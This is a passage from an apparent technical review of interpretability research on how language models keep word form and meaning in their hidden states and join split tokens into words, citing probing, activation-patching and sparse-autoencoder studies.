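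These figures probably understate how much a word's hidden states have in common. If vectors have similar lengths, the formula can't give a value much below their average cosine similarity. In layers 2 to 8 of GPT-2, that similarity was about 0.6 even for random words, so a value of 0.3 is too low for unadjusted vectors. The calculation may have subtracted the word's average vector first, as principal component analysis normally does. This would remove what the word's occurrences share, and the result would describe only how they differ.

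Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, kept the shared part. They studied words such as "walk", which can be a noun or a verb, and nouns that can be a subject or an object, in six small models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. For each word $i$ in each grammatical class $c$, they averaged the hidden states and split the average into four parts:

$$M[i,c]=\mu+\alpha(i)+\beta(c)+\gamma(i,c)$$

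Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $\alpha(i)$ is what word $i$ adds in both classes, $\beta(c)$ is what class $c$ adds to every word, and $\gamma(i,c)$ is specific to word $i$ in class $c$. The word explained 19 to 38 percent of the variation among individual hidden states, the class 1 to 3 percent, and the combination of word and class 2 to 8 percent. The remaining 56 to 72 percent depended on the context.

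Context accounts for most of the variation, but a substantial part still depends on which word it is. $\alpha(i)$ could represent the word's spelling or its meaning, because a word like "walk" keeps its spelling and much of its meaning from one sentence to the next.

### How readable the exact words remain

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* proves that two different texts almost certainly produce different hidden states at their last positions, so in one sense a model keeps the exact wording. For any two different texts, the squared distance between these states is a real-analytic function of the model's parameters, so it is zero either everywhere or only on a set of parameters with no volume. It isn't zero everywhere, because one can construct parameters that give the two texts different states. Random starting parameters therefore avoid this set with probability one,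 and the proof shows that gradient descent doesn't lead into it.

The same paper gives an algorithm that recovers a text exactly from one layer's hidden states at all positions. It tries tokens at the first position until one produces the observed state, then does the same at each later position. But the theorem also holds for an untrained network, which has learned nothing about words. It guarantees that hidden states differ, but not that the difference is large enough for later layers to use. The theorem therefore doesn't show how easily the layers can access the wording, which is what matters for word meaning.

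The training task affects how much information about the input token persists in deeper layers. Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, trained the same architecture on different tasks and estimated how much information each hidden state contained about its input token. In models that predict the next token, this information declined from layer to layer. In models like BERT, which predict masked tokens from the context on both sides, it declined at first and then rose again in the top two layers. These models are trained to predict the token at the current position, so their last layers must represent its identity again.

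Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, examined newer models: ordinary and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, and two embedding models, Qwen3-Embedding-8B and a version of Gemma 3 called KaLM. Developers train embedding models to turn each text into one vector, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors.

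For each layer, Rizwan and colleagues trained a linear probe to recover the current token:

$$z_i^{(\ell)} = W_\ell\, h_i^{(\ell)} + b_\ell$$

The probe compares $z_i^{(\ell)}$ with every row of the input table by cosine similarity and predicts the token whose row is closest. Accuracy was high in the earliest layers, fell to its lowest around the middle of the model, partly recovered, and then fell again near the end. Voita and colleagues instead found a steady decline in next-token models, although their models were much smaller and they measured information differently.

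A low probe score can be misleading when the token is a fragment of a word. If the hidden state at "ts" comes to represent "cats", the probe's score for token identity falls even though the model has identified the word. Fragments can't explain the whole decline, because many tokens in the test text are complete words.

In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) trained probes on 25 models to predict a word's dictionary form, such as "walk" for "walked", and its inflection, such as past tense. In English, accuracy for the dictionary form started between 80 and 100 percent and fell in deeper layers, while accuracy for inflection stayed near 90 percent or higher.

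A control test gives evidence against the idea that the layers discard a word's meaning and keep its grammar. Li and Subramani gave each word form a random label and trained the same probes on those labels. The probes did almost as well as on the real dictionary forms, so they had probably memorised individual word forms rather than detected what "walk" and "walked" share. The decline in accuracy on dictionary forms is therefore better evidence about word form than about meaning. For inflection, the probes scored 40 to 60 points higher than on the control.

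### Whether meaning replaces wording at mid-depth

Rizwan and colleagues tested how well layers represent meaning using MTEB, a collection of tests for text vectors. Performance on classification, retrieval and sentence similarity dipped or stalled in the middle layers, where tokens are hardest to read, and improved later. If layers exchanged wording for meaning, performance should have improved in those middle layers. Performance on reranking, which orders search results by relevance, hardly changed with depth, while clustering performance generally improved, but unevenly. Rizwan and colleagues call the region between 40 and 60 percent of a model's depth a valley in which both wording and meaning are hard to read.

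Most of these tests concern whole texts, but one used probes on two versions of Gemma 3 12B to identify the sense of a word in context. Accuracy again dipped in the middle layers, and it was no higher in the later layers than in the early ones. Rizwan and colleagues suggest that late hidden states represent the whole sequence more than the individual word. Another explanation is that the test partly measures word identity. It covers the 1,000 most frequent senses, and a probe can often be right by identifying the word and predicting its usual sense, so accuracy might fall because the word becomes harder to identify.

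*Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026) found nearly the opposite pattern for ambiguous words. In all three models tested (GPT-2, Llama and Qwen), the hidden states for two senses of a word moved apart through the early and middle layers, then partly converged again in the late layers. Yet the models' predictions differed most where the hidden states were closest together. The late layers evidently still distinguished the senses in a way that cosine similarity barely reflects.

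This weakens the case that the middle layers represent word meaning less well than the layers before and after them. Rizwan and colleagues' results are better evidence that text vectors from the middle layers work poorly on certain tests. A model can represent a word's sense well in a form that those tests don't measure.

### Similar words, different meanings

Rizwan and colleagues' main experiment contrasts shared wording with shared meaning. Each item has an anchor, a paraphrase with the same meaning, and a distractor that shares many of the anchor's words but means something else. For the anchor "Justin Fleming was originally from", the paraphrase is "Justin Fleming was native to" and the distractor is "Andrew Durante is originally from". This example comes from CounterFact, a collection of factual prompts. The experiment also uses SugarCrepe++, a collection of image captions with changed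 objects, attributes or relations.

For each layer, the researchers made a vector for the whole text, either by averaging the hidden states of all its tokens or by taking the last one. The success rate is

$$\mathrm{SR}_\ell=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(a,p,x)\in D}\mathbf{1}\Big[\mathrm{dist}_\ell(a,p)<\min\{\mathrm{dist}_\ell(a,x),\,\mathrm{dist}_\ell(p,x)\}\Big]$$

Here $D$ is the set of items, $a$ is the anchor, $p$ the paraphrase and $x$ the distractor. $\mathrm{dist}_\ell$ is the distance between two text vectors after scaling each to length 1. The bracketed term is 1 if the anchor and paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to the distractor, and 0 otherwise. If the three distances were in random order, the success rate would be one third.

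Distractors caused errors at every depth, but fewer in the later layers. The ordinary and instruction-tuned models had similar success rates until about the middle layers, then the tuned ones improved faster. The embedding models were nearly perfect on CounterFact. On SugarCrepe++, they did best when the main object changed and performed poorly when only an attribute or a relation changed.

These errors show that shared wording affects the similarity of text vectors, but they are much weaker evidence about word meaning. One SugarCrepe++ anchor is "A child holds a spoon and looks at a cupcake", and its distractor, "A child looks at a spoon and holds a cupcake", contains exactly the same words. If a model adds no position vectors at the input, the two sentences have the same average token vector there, so comparing those averages must fail the test. A deeper layer could represent "spoon", "holds"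 and "cupcake" perfectly and still fail, because the sentences differ only in how these meanings combine.

The distractors are also related in meaning. Both CounterFact prompts in the example are about where a person comes from, so vectors that represent the topic, or the kind of word that should come next, could reasonably be similar for the two prompts. Some of what Rizwan and colleagues call lexical influence may therefore be similarity of meaning that the test counts as an error.

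Shared wording can still distort automatic measures of summary quality. BERTScore, for example, matches hidden states between two texts. For 500 news articles, Rizwan and colleagues had a language model write distractors that reused an article's words without conveying its content. The distractor's BERTScore was at least as high as the real summary's in 64 percent of cases. With BARTScore, which uses the probability that a model assigns to the text, this happened in 20 percent.

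The 64 percent partly results from how BERTScore works. It finds the closest match for each token separately, so a text made from the article's own words has an advantage even if every hidden state represents its word correctly. The real summaries in this dataset also tend to use new wording.

Model editing provides evidence from a model's predictions rather than its vectors. Rizwan and colleagues made 2,000 factual edits to Llama 3 8B with AlphaEdit, a method that changes a model's weights while trying to leave other facts alone. They then tested the model on facts that should have stayed the same. Its top prediction changed for 56.6 percent of prompts worded like an edit and 49.3 percent of prompts worded differently. The 7.3-point difference due to wording was smaller than the general disruption caused by the edits.

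### Separate routes for words and concepts

Retaining exact wording helps a language model because it must predict exact tokens. For example, it can't continue a quotation or repeat a surname from the meaning alone. Word form can therefore persist in a model that has also represented the meaning.

Earlier work had identified induction heads, attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current text and copy the token that followed it. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) calls these token induction heads and presents evidence that models also have concept induction heads, which copy whole words.

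They found the second kind of head by activation patching. They took each head's output at the position just before a repeated name and copied it into a prompt without the earlier occurrence of the name. Some heads' outputs raised the probability of the name's *second* token, even though they came from a position before the name began. These heads probably transmit the whole name and not just its first token. They also tend to attend to the last token of a multi-token word, which is where a whole-word representation should form.

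To test what token heads and concept heads do, Feucht and colleagues replaced the outputs of selected heads with their averages. Without token heads, Llama-2-7b could no longer copy random tokens, but it could still translate words and give synonyms. Without concept heads, it got worse at translation, synonyms and antonyms but could still copy. Either kind of head was enough to copy ordinary English words. Llama 3 and OLMo 2 behaved similarly, but the results for Pythia were less clear.

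Llama-2-7b wrote a paraphrase when asked to copy a sentence with 32 of its token heads removed. This shows that meaning was available to the model even where it would normally reproduce the exact words. Copying the outputs of 80 concept heads from a Spanish-to-Italian translation prompt into a Japanese-to-Chinese one tended to make the model produce the word from the Spanish prompt, but in Chinese. These heads therefore transmit information that is largely independent of how any one language writes the word.

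The need to copy is a weaker explanation for the embedding models' errors, since their task is to compare meanings. But both models started as text generators, and later training may not have removed what they learned for that purpose. Their errors with attributes and relations could also come from combining words incorrectly.

### Word form and meaning in the same hidden state

If separate heads read word form and meaning, one hidden state can contain both. Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, used the heads' weights to separate them. For each head, the product of two weight matrices, $O$ and $V$, determines what the head copies from a hidden state. They added these products for the 80 highest-ranked concept heads:

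$$L_C=\sum_{(\ell,k)\in C} O_{(\ell,k)}V_{(\ell,k)}$$

Here $C$ is the set of heads, and $(\ell,k)$ is head $k$ in layer $\ell$. Multiplying a hidden state by $L_C$ should emphasize the information that the concept heads read from it. Multiplying by the same sum over token heads should emphasize word form.

They then tried word2vec's vector arithmetic in Llama-2-7b. For example, "Athens" minus "Greece" plus "China" should give a vector whose nearest neighbour is "Beijing". Accuracy was 47 percent with the original hidden states and 80 percent after the concept transformation. The token transformation worked better for changes of spelling, such as "coding" minus "code" plus "dance" giving "dancing". Either transformation worked for plural nouns, which makes sense because a plural changes both spelling and meaning.

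These calculations needed only about 256 of the 4,096 directions in the transformed space. The candidates were only the words in each task, so the 80 percent result would probably be lower with the whole vocabulary. Still, the gain shows that information about word form can hide relations of meaning when researchers compare complete hidden states. This is another reason to be cautious about similarity scores like those in the triplet test.

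Work with sparse autoencoders shows that a large part of a hidden state can depend on the current token. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that approximates each hidden state as a sum of a few vectors, called features, from a large learned set. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to a recognisable concept. In *Tokenized SAEs*, Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) estimated that 35 to 45 percent of the features in a published GPT-2 autoencoder mostly reconstruct common single tokens.

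They therefore added a lookup table with one vector per token, so that the features could represent the rest:

$$\hat h_i = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,f_i + b + W_{\mathrm{lookup}}[t_i]$$

Here $f_i$ contains the strengths of the active features, $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ contains their vectors, and $b$ is a fixed vector. Each row of the lookup table starts as the hidden state the model computes when that row's token appears alone after the start-of-text marker, and training then adjusts the row.

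In layer 8 of GPT-2, the new autoencoder used about 25 percent fewer active features than an ordinary one to reach the same accuracy. In Pythia-1.4B, Dooms and Wilhelm replaced hidden states with autoencoder reconstructions and measured the relative increase in the model's prediction error.

| Layer of Pythia-1.4B | Ordinary autoencoder | With token lookup |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 7.6% | 4.5% |
| 16 | 8.1% | 5.5% |
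| 20 | 15.5% | 12.1% |

The table removed about 41 percent of the added error at layer 12 but only 22 percent at layer 20. The current token still explains part of the hidden state in later layers, but less than in earlier ones. The Pythia autoencoders were trained only briefly, so these percentages may change with more training.

The lookup vectors may include a word's usual meaning as well as its form, because they start from what the layers compute for a token without context. The large token-specific part of a deep hidden state is therefore compatible with the layers having built the meaning.

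### Lasting effects of the tokenizer

The tokenizer could also influence what a model represents even if each hidden state keeps no trace of the exact words. *Tokens, the oft-overlooked appetizer* (Zimmerman, Hudon and colleagues, 2024) argues that tokens are the basic units from which a model builds meaning and that they determine which patterns of use it can learn. A text-only model learns from how tokens occur together, so a tokenizer that splits meaningful parts of words can obscure useful patterns. The tokenizer's training text can also introduce unwanted content into the vocabulary, and the paper warns that later safety training may not remove the effects of that content.

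Their first claim contrasts with Bochkov's description of token vectors as structural units with no meaning of their own. The second claim doesn't require token vectors to contain meaning, because the layers could learn the patterns instead. Haslett's finding that token boundaries shift similarity judgements is evidence for such an effect.

Zimmerman and colleagues also followed the vectors of a few example tokens through the layers of RoBERTa-large. These examples can illustrate how token representations change, but a few tokens in one model can't show how much of the change is due to the tokenizer. A direct test would be to train otherwise identical models with different tokenizers and compare how they represent the same words.

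## Intervening on the layers that join fragments into words

Researchers can find out which parts of the layers join fragments by using activation patching, which copies one part's output from a run where the joining works into a run where it fails. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) did this with thousands of words in Llama2-7B. They number layers from zero, so their "Layer 1" is the second of the model's 32 layers.

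### Measuring whether a split word came together

Busigin and Pinter collected 8,933 English words that have their own token in Llama 2. They ran the model on each word as a single token and again with the word split into two. Their measure, canonicity, compares the two runs near the end of the model:

$$\text{canonicity}=\cos\big(h^{(30)}_{\text{split}},\,h^{(30)}_{\text{whole}}\big)$$

Here $h^{(30)}_{\text{split}}$ is the hidden state after Layer 30 at the word's last piece, and $h^{(30)}_{\text{whole}}$ is the hidden state after the same layer when the word is one token. Both states come from the second-to-last layer because the last layer reshapes the hidden state to predict the next token.

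A canonicity near 1 means the split hardly matters by this point. Failures still score well above 0, with the lowest-scoring fifth of splits averaging 0.65.

Splits with higher canonicity also lead to predictions closer to those for the whole word. The most likely next token was the same as for the whole word 78 percent of the time in the highest fifth by canonicity, compared with 24 percent in the lowest fifth. For example, after "ad" + "vanced", the model predicts continuations such as "technology", much as it does after the single token "advanced". After "advance" + "d", it predicts "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" were the start of "draft" or "diet".

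### Exchanging outputs between two words

To separate the roles of attention and the feed-forward layers, Busigin and Pinter paired words that share one of their two tokens. In each pair, the model reconstructs one word well and the other badly.

| Shared token | Higher canonicity | Lower canonicity |
|---|---|---|
| Last | po + or (0.91) | err + or (0.48) |
| First | fo + lder (0.94) | fo + od (0.51) |

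"Poor" and "error" end in the same token, so the last position starts with the same token vector in both runs. Any later difference there must come from the first token, through attention. "Folder" and "food" begin with the same token, so the last position attends to the same first token in both runs, and the difference starts with the second token. The experiment used 6,409 pairs with the same last token and 6,254 with the same first token, all with a canonicity gap of at least 0.30.

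Activation patching then works as follows. The researchers run the model on "po" + "or" and save, for example, the output of Layer 1 attention at "or". They run the model on "err" + "or", replace the same output with the saved one, and let the remaining layers continue as usual. Finally, they measure how similar the hidden state after Layer 30 is to that of the whole word "poor". If the saved output contains what the model needs to form "poor", the "error" run should move towards "poor". The score is

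$$\text{gap closed}=\frac{s_{\text{patched}}-s_{\text{failed}}}{s_{\text{successful}}-s_{\text{failed}}}$$

where each $s$ is a similarity to the word that supplied the patch. For pairs with the same last token, patching Layer 1 attention raised the average similarity from 0.44 to 0.69, and the successful splits reached 0.91. The patch therefore closed $(0.69-0.44)/(0.91-0.44)$, or 53 percent, of the gap. No other single component in any layer had a larger effect on these pairs, and patches before Layer 1 had none.

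The patch also changed the model's predictions. The patched run's top prediction matched that of the supplying word 27.6 percent of the time, up from 3.5 percent without the patch. With attention output from an unrelated word, the figure was 3.9 percent.

Busigin and Pinter tested whether the effect comes from joining fragments, since early attention also moves information between ordinary words. They used pairs such as "the cat" and "a cat" for comparison. By a measure that suits both cases, the patch closed 50.8 percent of the gap for split words and 6.2 percent for separate words.

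For pairs like "folder" and "food", patching Layer 1 attention closed only 1 percent of the gap. The words in each pair share their first token, so attention writes almost the same vector in both runs (the average cosine similarity is 0.95) and the patch changes little. The small effect therefore doesn't show that attention is unimportant for these words. Patching the output of the Layer 1 feed-forward layer closed 53 percent of the gap. Busigin and Pinter conclude that attention brings in information about the first token and the feed-forward layer combines it with the second.

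The evidence for the combining step is weaker than the evidence for the transfer. Patching the feed-forward output from "folder" into the "food" run brings in information about "lder", which that run otherwise lacks. Part of the 53 percent could therefore come from supplying the right second piece rather than a combined word. Patching in the output from another word ending in "lder", such as "holder", would help separate these two effects. The pairs with the same last token provide some evidence of combining, since patching a feed-forward output closed up to 28 percent of the gap, at Layer 2. The second piece was the same in both runs, so the information transferred by the patch must have depended on the first piece.

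### What attention transmits

Three of the 32 attention heads in Layer 1 account for most of the attention effect. Head 27 alone closes 17 percent of the gap, and heads 24 and 28 together close 7 percent. All three close 39 percent, well above the 24 percent expected from adding those effects, so the heads depend on one another.

Patching what these heads copy from the first token reproduces almost the whole effect, while patching where they attend changes almost nothing. The heads evidently attend to the first token in failed runs too, but the information there is different.

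The vectors that these heads write point only slightly towards the stored token vector of the whole word, with an average cosine similarity of 0.053. Two random vectors with 4,096 numbers typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.016 in magnitude, so the alignment is small but larger than expected by chance. Attention adds a small change that depends on the first piece, and later computation must finish constructing the word.

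Removing the Layer 1 feed-forward output at the last piece lowers canonicity from 0.95 to 0.78. Removing any single feed-forward output after Layer 3 leaves it above 0.93. The model therefore does most of the joining of two-token words in its first four layers, although this test might miss layers that can replace one another.

### Longer words and other models

Busigin and Pinter split words into more pieces and patched the whole hidden state at the last piece, one layer at a time. When only the first piece differed between the paired words, patching closed 80 percent of the gap by Layer 2 for words split into two pieces, Layer 5 for three and Layer 6 for six. The third piece adds about three layers, and each piece after that adds less than one.

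The middle tokens help pass along information about the first token. The researchers took a successful run and replaced the hidden states at the middle positions with those from the failed run of the paired word. Both words have the same middle tokens, so any drop in canonicity must come from changing the information about the first token that those positions had already received. Replacing all the middle states reduced canonicity by up to 9 percent in three-token words and 21 percent in five-token words.

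In five-token words, replacing the middle states together reduced canonicity by 1.6 times the sum of the reductions from replacing each one separately, which suggests that one middle position can partly make up for damage to another. Most of the canonicity remained even after the joint replacement. The last position can also attend directly to the first piece, so information probably does not reach it only through the middle positions.

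Both steps, transfer by attention and further processing by feed-forward layers, appeared in all twelve models tested. The number of layers these steps took depended on how the model represents position. The table gives the first layer at which 80 percent of the gap had closed.

| Position method | Models | Two tokens | Four tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotary encoding | GPT-J, Pythia (three sizes), Llama 2, Gemma 2 | 1–3 | 5–6 |
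| ALiBi | BLOOM | 5 | 17 |
| Learned position vectors | GPT-2 (two sizes), GPT-Neo, OPT (two sizes) | 5–10 | 11–17 |

Rotary encoding rotates the vectors that attention compares, so the comparison reflects the distance between two tokens. ALiBi lowers attention scores in proportion to distance. Models with learned position vectors must compute distances from absolute positions. Busigin and Pinter suggest that a head can single out the preceding piece more easily when distance is directly available, but they haven't tested this.

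Model size, tokenizer and training text don't explain the pattern. GPT-J and GPT-Neo share a tokenizer and a training collection, yet GPT-J reaches the 80 percent mark at Layer 1 and GPT-Neo at Layer 5. GPT-J is larger, but the smallest Pythia model, with 410 million parameters, reaches the mark by Layer 3. The twelve models still differ in many ways, so a proper test would train models that differ only in their position method.

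*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) reports an earlier observation that fits the pattern. Attention in the earliest layers has a strong causal effect at the last token of a name in GPT-J, which uses rotary encoding, but not in GPT-2 XL, which uses learned position vectors. The paper suggests that GPT-J is recognising the name's tokens as a unit at this point.

### Reading the joining heads from the weights

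Patching shows what happens on chosen inputs. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, instead looked for signs of joining in the weights of the smallest GPT-2 model, without running it. They studied the first layer, where attention still works directly on stored vectors. The score that determines how much position $i$ attends to an earlier position $j$ can then be split into six terms:

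$$s_{ij}=\frac{e_iWe_j^\top+p_iWp_j^\top+p_iWe_j^\top+e_iWp_j^\top}{\sigma_i\sigma_j}+\frac{b\,e_j^\top+b\,p_j^\top}{\sigma_j}$$

Here $e$ is a token vector, $p$ is a position vector, $W$ and $b$ come from the head's weights, and $\sigma$ comes from the normalisation step. The term $e_iWe_j^\top$ measures how strongly the head connects two tokens regardless of their positions, so it can be computed for every pair of tokens in the vocabulary.

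For the fragment "iens", head 7 gives its highest score out of 50,257 tokens to " sap" and its second highest to "Al", which complete "sapiens" and "Aliens". For " Jackson", the top tokens include " Peter", " Jesse" and " Michael". Kamoda and colleagues tested whether each head ranks a token's frequent predecessors in web text above other tokens. Head 7 scored 0.88 and the lowest head scored 0.29, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. The two terms that contain only position vectors add a preference for nearby tokens, so together the terms favour tokens that are close and related.

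The stored vectors therefore play a role in joining fragments into words, even if they contain little meaning. The vectors for " sap" and "iens" hold information that, together with the head's weights, marks them as a likely pair. But separate words can also form frequent pairs, so the score doesn't measure only the joining of fragments.

The first layer may attend to the right token long before the model makes much use of it to form the word. In the two larger GPT-2 models that Busigin and Pinter tested, patching the hidden state after Layer 1 closed only 2.3 percent of the gap, and patching didn't close 80 percent until Layer 7. Kamoda and colleagues leave open how the model avoids joining a complete word to the word before it.

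### Predicting which splits will fail

If joining happens early, the early hidden states should show whether it has worked. Busigin and Pinter took the fifth of splits with the highest canonicity and the fifth with the lowest, averaged the Layer 2 hidden states in each group, and used the difference as a direction:

$$\hat d=\frac{\mu_{\text{high}}-\mu_{\text{low}}}{\lVert\mu_{\text{high}}-\mu_{\text{low}}\rVert}$$

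A new split's score is how far its hidden state lies along $\hat d$. The AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, was 0.94 for isolated words in Llama2-7B. It was 0.97 when the researchers placed the split words in Wikipedia sentences and fitted a new direction in that setting. The direction fitted on isolated words also transferred to unseen words in sentences, with an AUROC of 0.91.

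Leaving out the middle 60 percent of splits makes the task easier, since success and failure are hardest to distinguish in those cases. The predictor may also rely partly on which piece comes last. The researchers put all splits of a word in either the training data or the test data, but different words ending in the same piece could appear in both. If splits ending in pieces like "d" often fail, the predictor could learn that without detecting whether a word has formed. Its accuracy rises over the first layers, though, so it probably uses more than the identity of the last piece.

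Busigin and Pinter suggest that such a predictor could flag tokenization failures before a model finishes its response. It would first have to work on words that the tokenizer normally splits. They measure canonicity by comparing a split word with its single-token version, so they tested only words that the tokenizer normally leaves whole. Rare words, technical terms and many names have no single-token version. A model might also represent a split word in a usable form that differs from the single token's, and canonicity would count that as a partial failure.

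### Retrieval or composition

Kaplan and colleagues say that the feed-forward layers retrieve a word from an inner lexicon. Busigin and Pinter argue that the layers compose it instead. To test this, they multiplied the Layer 1 feed-forward output by a factor $\alpha$ between 0 and 4. Canonicity rose smoothly from 0.78 at $\alpha=0$ to 0.95 at the normal value of 1, and then declined. They conclude that the lack of a step or threshold rules out discrete key-value retrieval.

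The key-value account comes from Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. It writes the output of a feed-forward layer as a weighted sum:

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x)=\sum_i m_i v_i,\qquad m_i=f(x\cdot k_i)$$

Each key $k_i$ responds to some pattern in the input, $f$ is the layer's non-linear function, and $m_i$ determines how much of the stored vector $v_i$ the layer adds. The researchers took 160 of these keys from a 16-layer model and looked at the text that activated each one most strongly. People found at least one pattern for every key. In the lower layers, these were mostly surface patterns, such as text that ends in "substitutes".

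Even in this account, retrieval usually combines many entries. A typical input activated between 10 and 50 percent of the 4,096 keys in a layer. In at least 68 percent of cases, the token ranked highest in the layer's output was not the top token of any individual stored vector. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still describes the feed-forward layer with the same sum.

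The scaling test can't rule out a lexicon of this kind. Multiplying the output by $\alpha$ multiplies every weight $m_i$ by $\alpha$, so the sum changes smoothly. Kaplan and colleagues contrast their "soft" lexicon with a key-value dictionary because the soft lexicon combines several vectors, so their account would predict a smooth response. If other layers also hold the word, that could explain why canonicity is still 0.78 when the Layer 1 output is removed.

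The test doesn't even rule out a strict dictionary. Suppose the layer looks up exactly one vector $v$ and adds it to the hidden state $r$, and that $r$ and $v$ are perpendicular and equally long. The cosine similarity between the scaled result and the normal one is

$$\cos(r+\alpha v,\;r+v)=\frac{1+\alpha}{\sqrt{2(1+\alpha^2)}}$$

This is 0.71 at $\alpha=0$, 1 at $\alpha=1$ and 0.86 at $\alpha=4$. It rises and falls smoothly, like the measured curve, even though the lookup is all or nothing. Later layers could turn a gradual change into a sudden one, but a sudden change produced that way would not show how Layer 1's output is determined.

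A better test would change the layer's input by gradually blending the attention signal from "po" into the one from "err". Researchers could then see whether the feed-forward output at "or" shifts steadily from "error" to "poor" or switches abruptly.

In the same experiments, the model also succeeded with unusual splits, such as "poor" as "po" + "or". Training almost never presents the word this way, so the model can't have learned an entry for that exact token sequence from many examples. This counts against a dictionary with exact keys. The layers must respond to cues that the unusual split shares with sequences the model has seen.

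The failures count against a general rule that builds words from the meanings of their parts. Such a rule should easily handle "advance" + "d" and "show" + "n", because each is a verb plus its ordinary ending. Yet "show" + "n" has a canonicity of 0.29, while "sh" + "own", whose parts have nothing to do with showing, has 0.96. Busigin and Pinter chose these examples from the words with the largest differences between splits, so they don't show how common such reversals are. One possible reason for the reversals is that very few words end in a long piece such as "vanced", while thousands end in "d".

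The results suggest associations that are specific to particular words but still work when the input is inexact. Either "soft lexicon" or "learned composition" could describe this, and the two descriptions predict mostly the same results for known words. Tests on non-words would distinguish them better, because a lexicon has no entry for a non-word.

### Whole questions in single letters

Canonicity concerns one word at a time. In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) intervened while models answered multiple-choice questions split into single characters, to test whether the models form words along the way.

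Yang and colleagues blocked attention between letters that belong to the same canonical token and left all other attention intact. The answer position could still attend to every letter, but the letters of a word could no longer exchange information. Accuracy fell substantially when the block started in the early layers and much less when it started later. Blocking only the first five layers also made the canonical tokens harder to decode from the hidden states. These results are good evidence that the models rely on joining letters within words. However, the mask as they write it also stops each letter from attending to itself, which could itself impair the models somewhat.

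In another experiment, they removed the direction of the recovered word from the hidden states at its letters:

$$h_{\text{new}}=h-(h\cdot w)\,w$$

Here $h$ is the hidden state at one of the letters, and $w$ is the output-table vector of the canonical token. If $w$ has length 1, the formula removes the part of $h$ that points along $w$. The researchers applied it from a chosen layer to the end of the model. Accuracy dropped sharply when they started in an early layer and hardly changed when they started in a late one. In Llama-3.2-3B, only about a quarter of the tokens were decodable in the early layers, but starting the removal there still greatly reduced accuracy. The model seems to depend on the word being present early on, and later layers can use what the word has already contributed.

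Yang and colleagues conclude that models are robust to character tokens because they recover words, not because they reason directly over characters. The recovery scores support this conclusion less strongly than the interventions do. The score is the share of a question's canonical tokens that appear among the five best matches in the input table at any letter. The results table shows the score at each model's best layer on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions.

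| Model | Accuracy, canonical tokens | Change with characters | Tokens recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 96.8% | −3.5 points | 96.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.6% | −2.3 points | 53.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 88.6% | −35.8 points | 69.9% |

Qwen loses the least accuracy although only about half of its tokens are recoverable. Llama has a higher recovery score but loses the most accuracy. For tokens of five or more characters, which include most words that matter in a science question, Qwen's score is only 39 percent. Mistral-7B recovers tokens much as Qwen does but loses 58.4 points.

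Yang and colleagues find a closer match within model families, where larger models recover more tokens early and lose less accuracy. They acknowledge that differences between families are hard to explain. Qwen may represent words in a form that doesn't resemble its input table, or it may need fewer complete words than the theory implies, and the recovery score can't distinguish between these explanations.

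### Neurons and heads that respond to typos

When a word is misspelled, a model has to correct the error as well as join the word's fragments. In *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025) looked for parts of the model that specialise in handling misspellings. They gave models dictionary definitions and asked for the word being defined, such as "cygnet" for "a young swan". They then inserted a random letter or digit into an important word in the definition, turning "young" into "youneg".

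A typo usually changes the number of tokens too. To separate the two effects, the researchers made a third version of each definition, with correct spelling but as many tokens as the misspelled one. They scored each neuron by

$$\Delta_n=s_n^{\text{typo}}-\max\big(s_n^{\text{clean}},\,s_n^{\text{split}}\big)$$

where each $s$ is the neuron's average activation on one version. The 0.5 percent of neurons with the highest scores are the "typo neurons". "Typo heads" are the 1.5 percent of attention heads whose attention becomes more concentrated or more spread out by the largest amount. In practice, most of them spread their attention more widely when there was a typo.

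The researchers then set the outputs of the typo neurons, or the attention scores of the typo heads, to zero in Gemma 2 models. They compared this with disabling an equal number of randomly chosen neurons or heads. They used only definitions that the models could solve when spelled correctly.

| Disabled parts | 2B clean | 2B typo | 9B clean | 9B typo | 27B clean | 27B typo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
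| None | 100% | 86% | 100% | 93% | 100% | 95% |
| Random neurons | 98% | 87% | 99% | 96% | 98% | 94% |
| Typo neurons | 84% | 73% | 93% | 90% | 96% | 91% |
| Random heads | 87% | 80% | 80% | 76% | 35% | 33% |
| Typo heads | 81% | 75% | 89% | 81% | 69% | 67% |

Disabling typo neurons harms performance more than disabling random ones, but the name is misleading. In the 2B model, disabling typo neurons lowered scores by 16 points on correctly spelled definitions and 13 on misspelled ones. The drops were 7 and 3 points in the 9B model, and 4 and 4 in the 27B model. If these neurons mainly repaired typos, disabling them should have lowered scores more on the misspelled definitions. Tsuji and colleagues accept that the neurons also help to process ordinary text.

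The case for typo heads is weaker still. In the 9B and 27B models, disabling random heads did more damage than disabling typo heads, so these results provide no evidence that the larger models have heads that specialise in typos. The researchers ran each experiment only once, and the random selection in the 27B model may have included a few essential heads by chance, which could explain the model's fall to 33 percent.

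Tsuji and colleagues also note that their selection method cannot distinguish neurons that repair a typo from neurons that the typo has disrupted, since both can be unusually active. In Gemma 2, definitions that the model still solved correctly activated more typo neurons between 20 and 40 percent of the way through the layers. Repair may therefore depend on layers after the ones that join the tokens of two-token words, which would make sense if the model also uses the rest of the sentence.

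### Names and deleted layers

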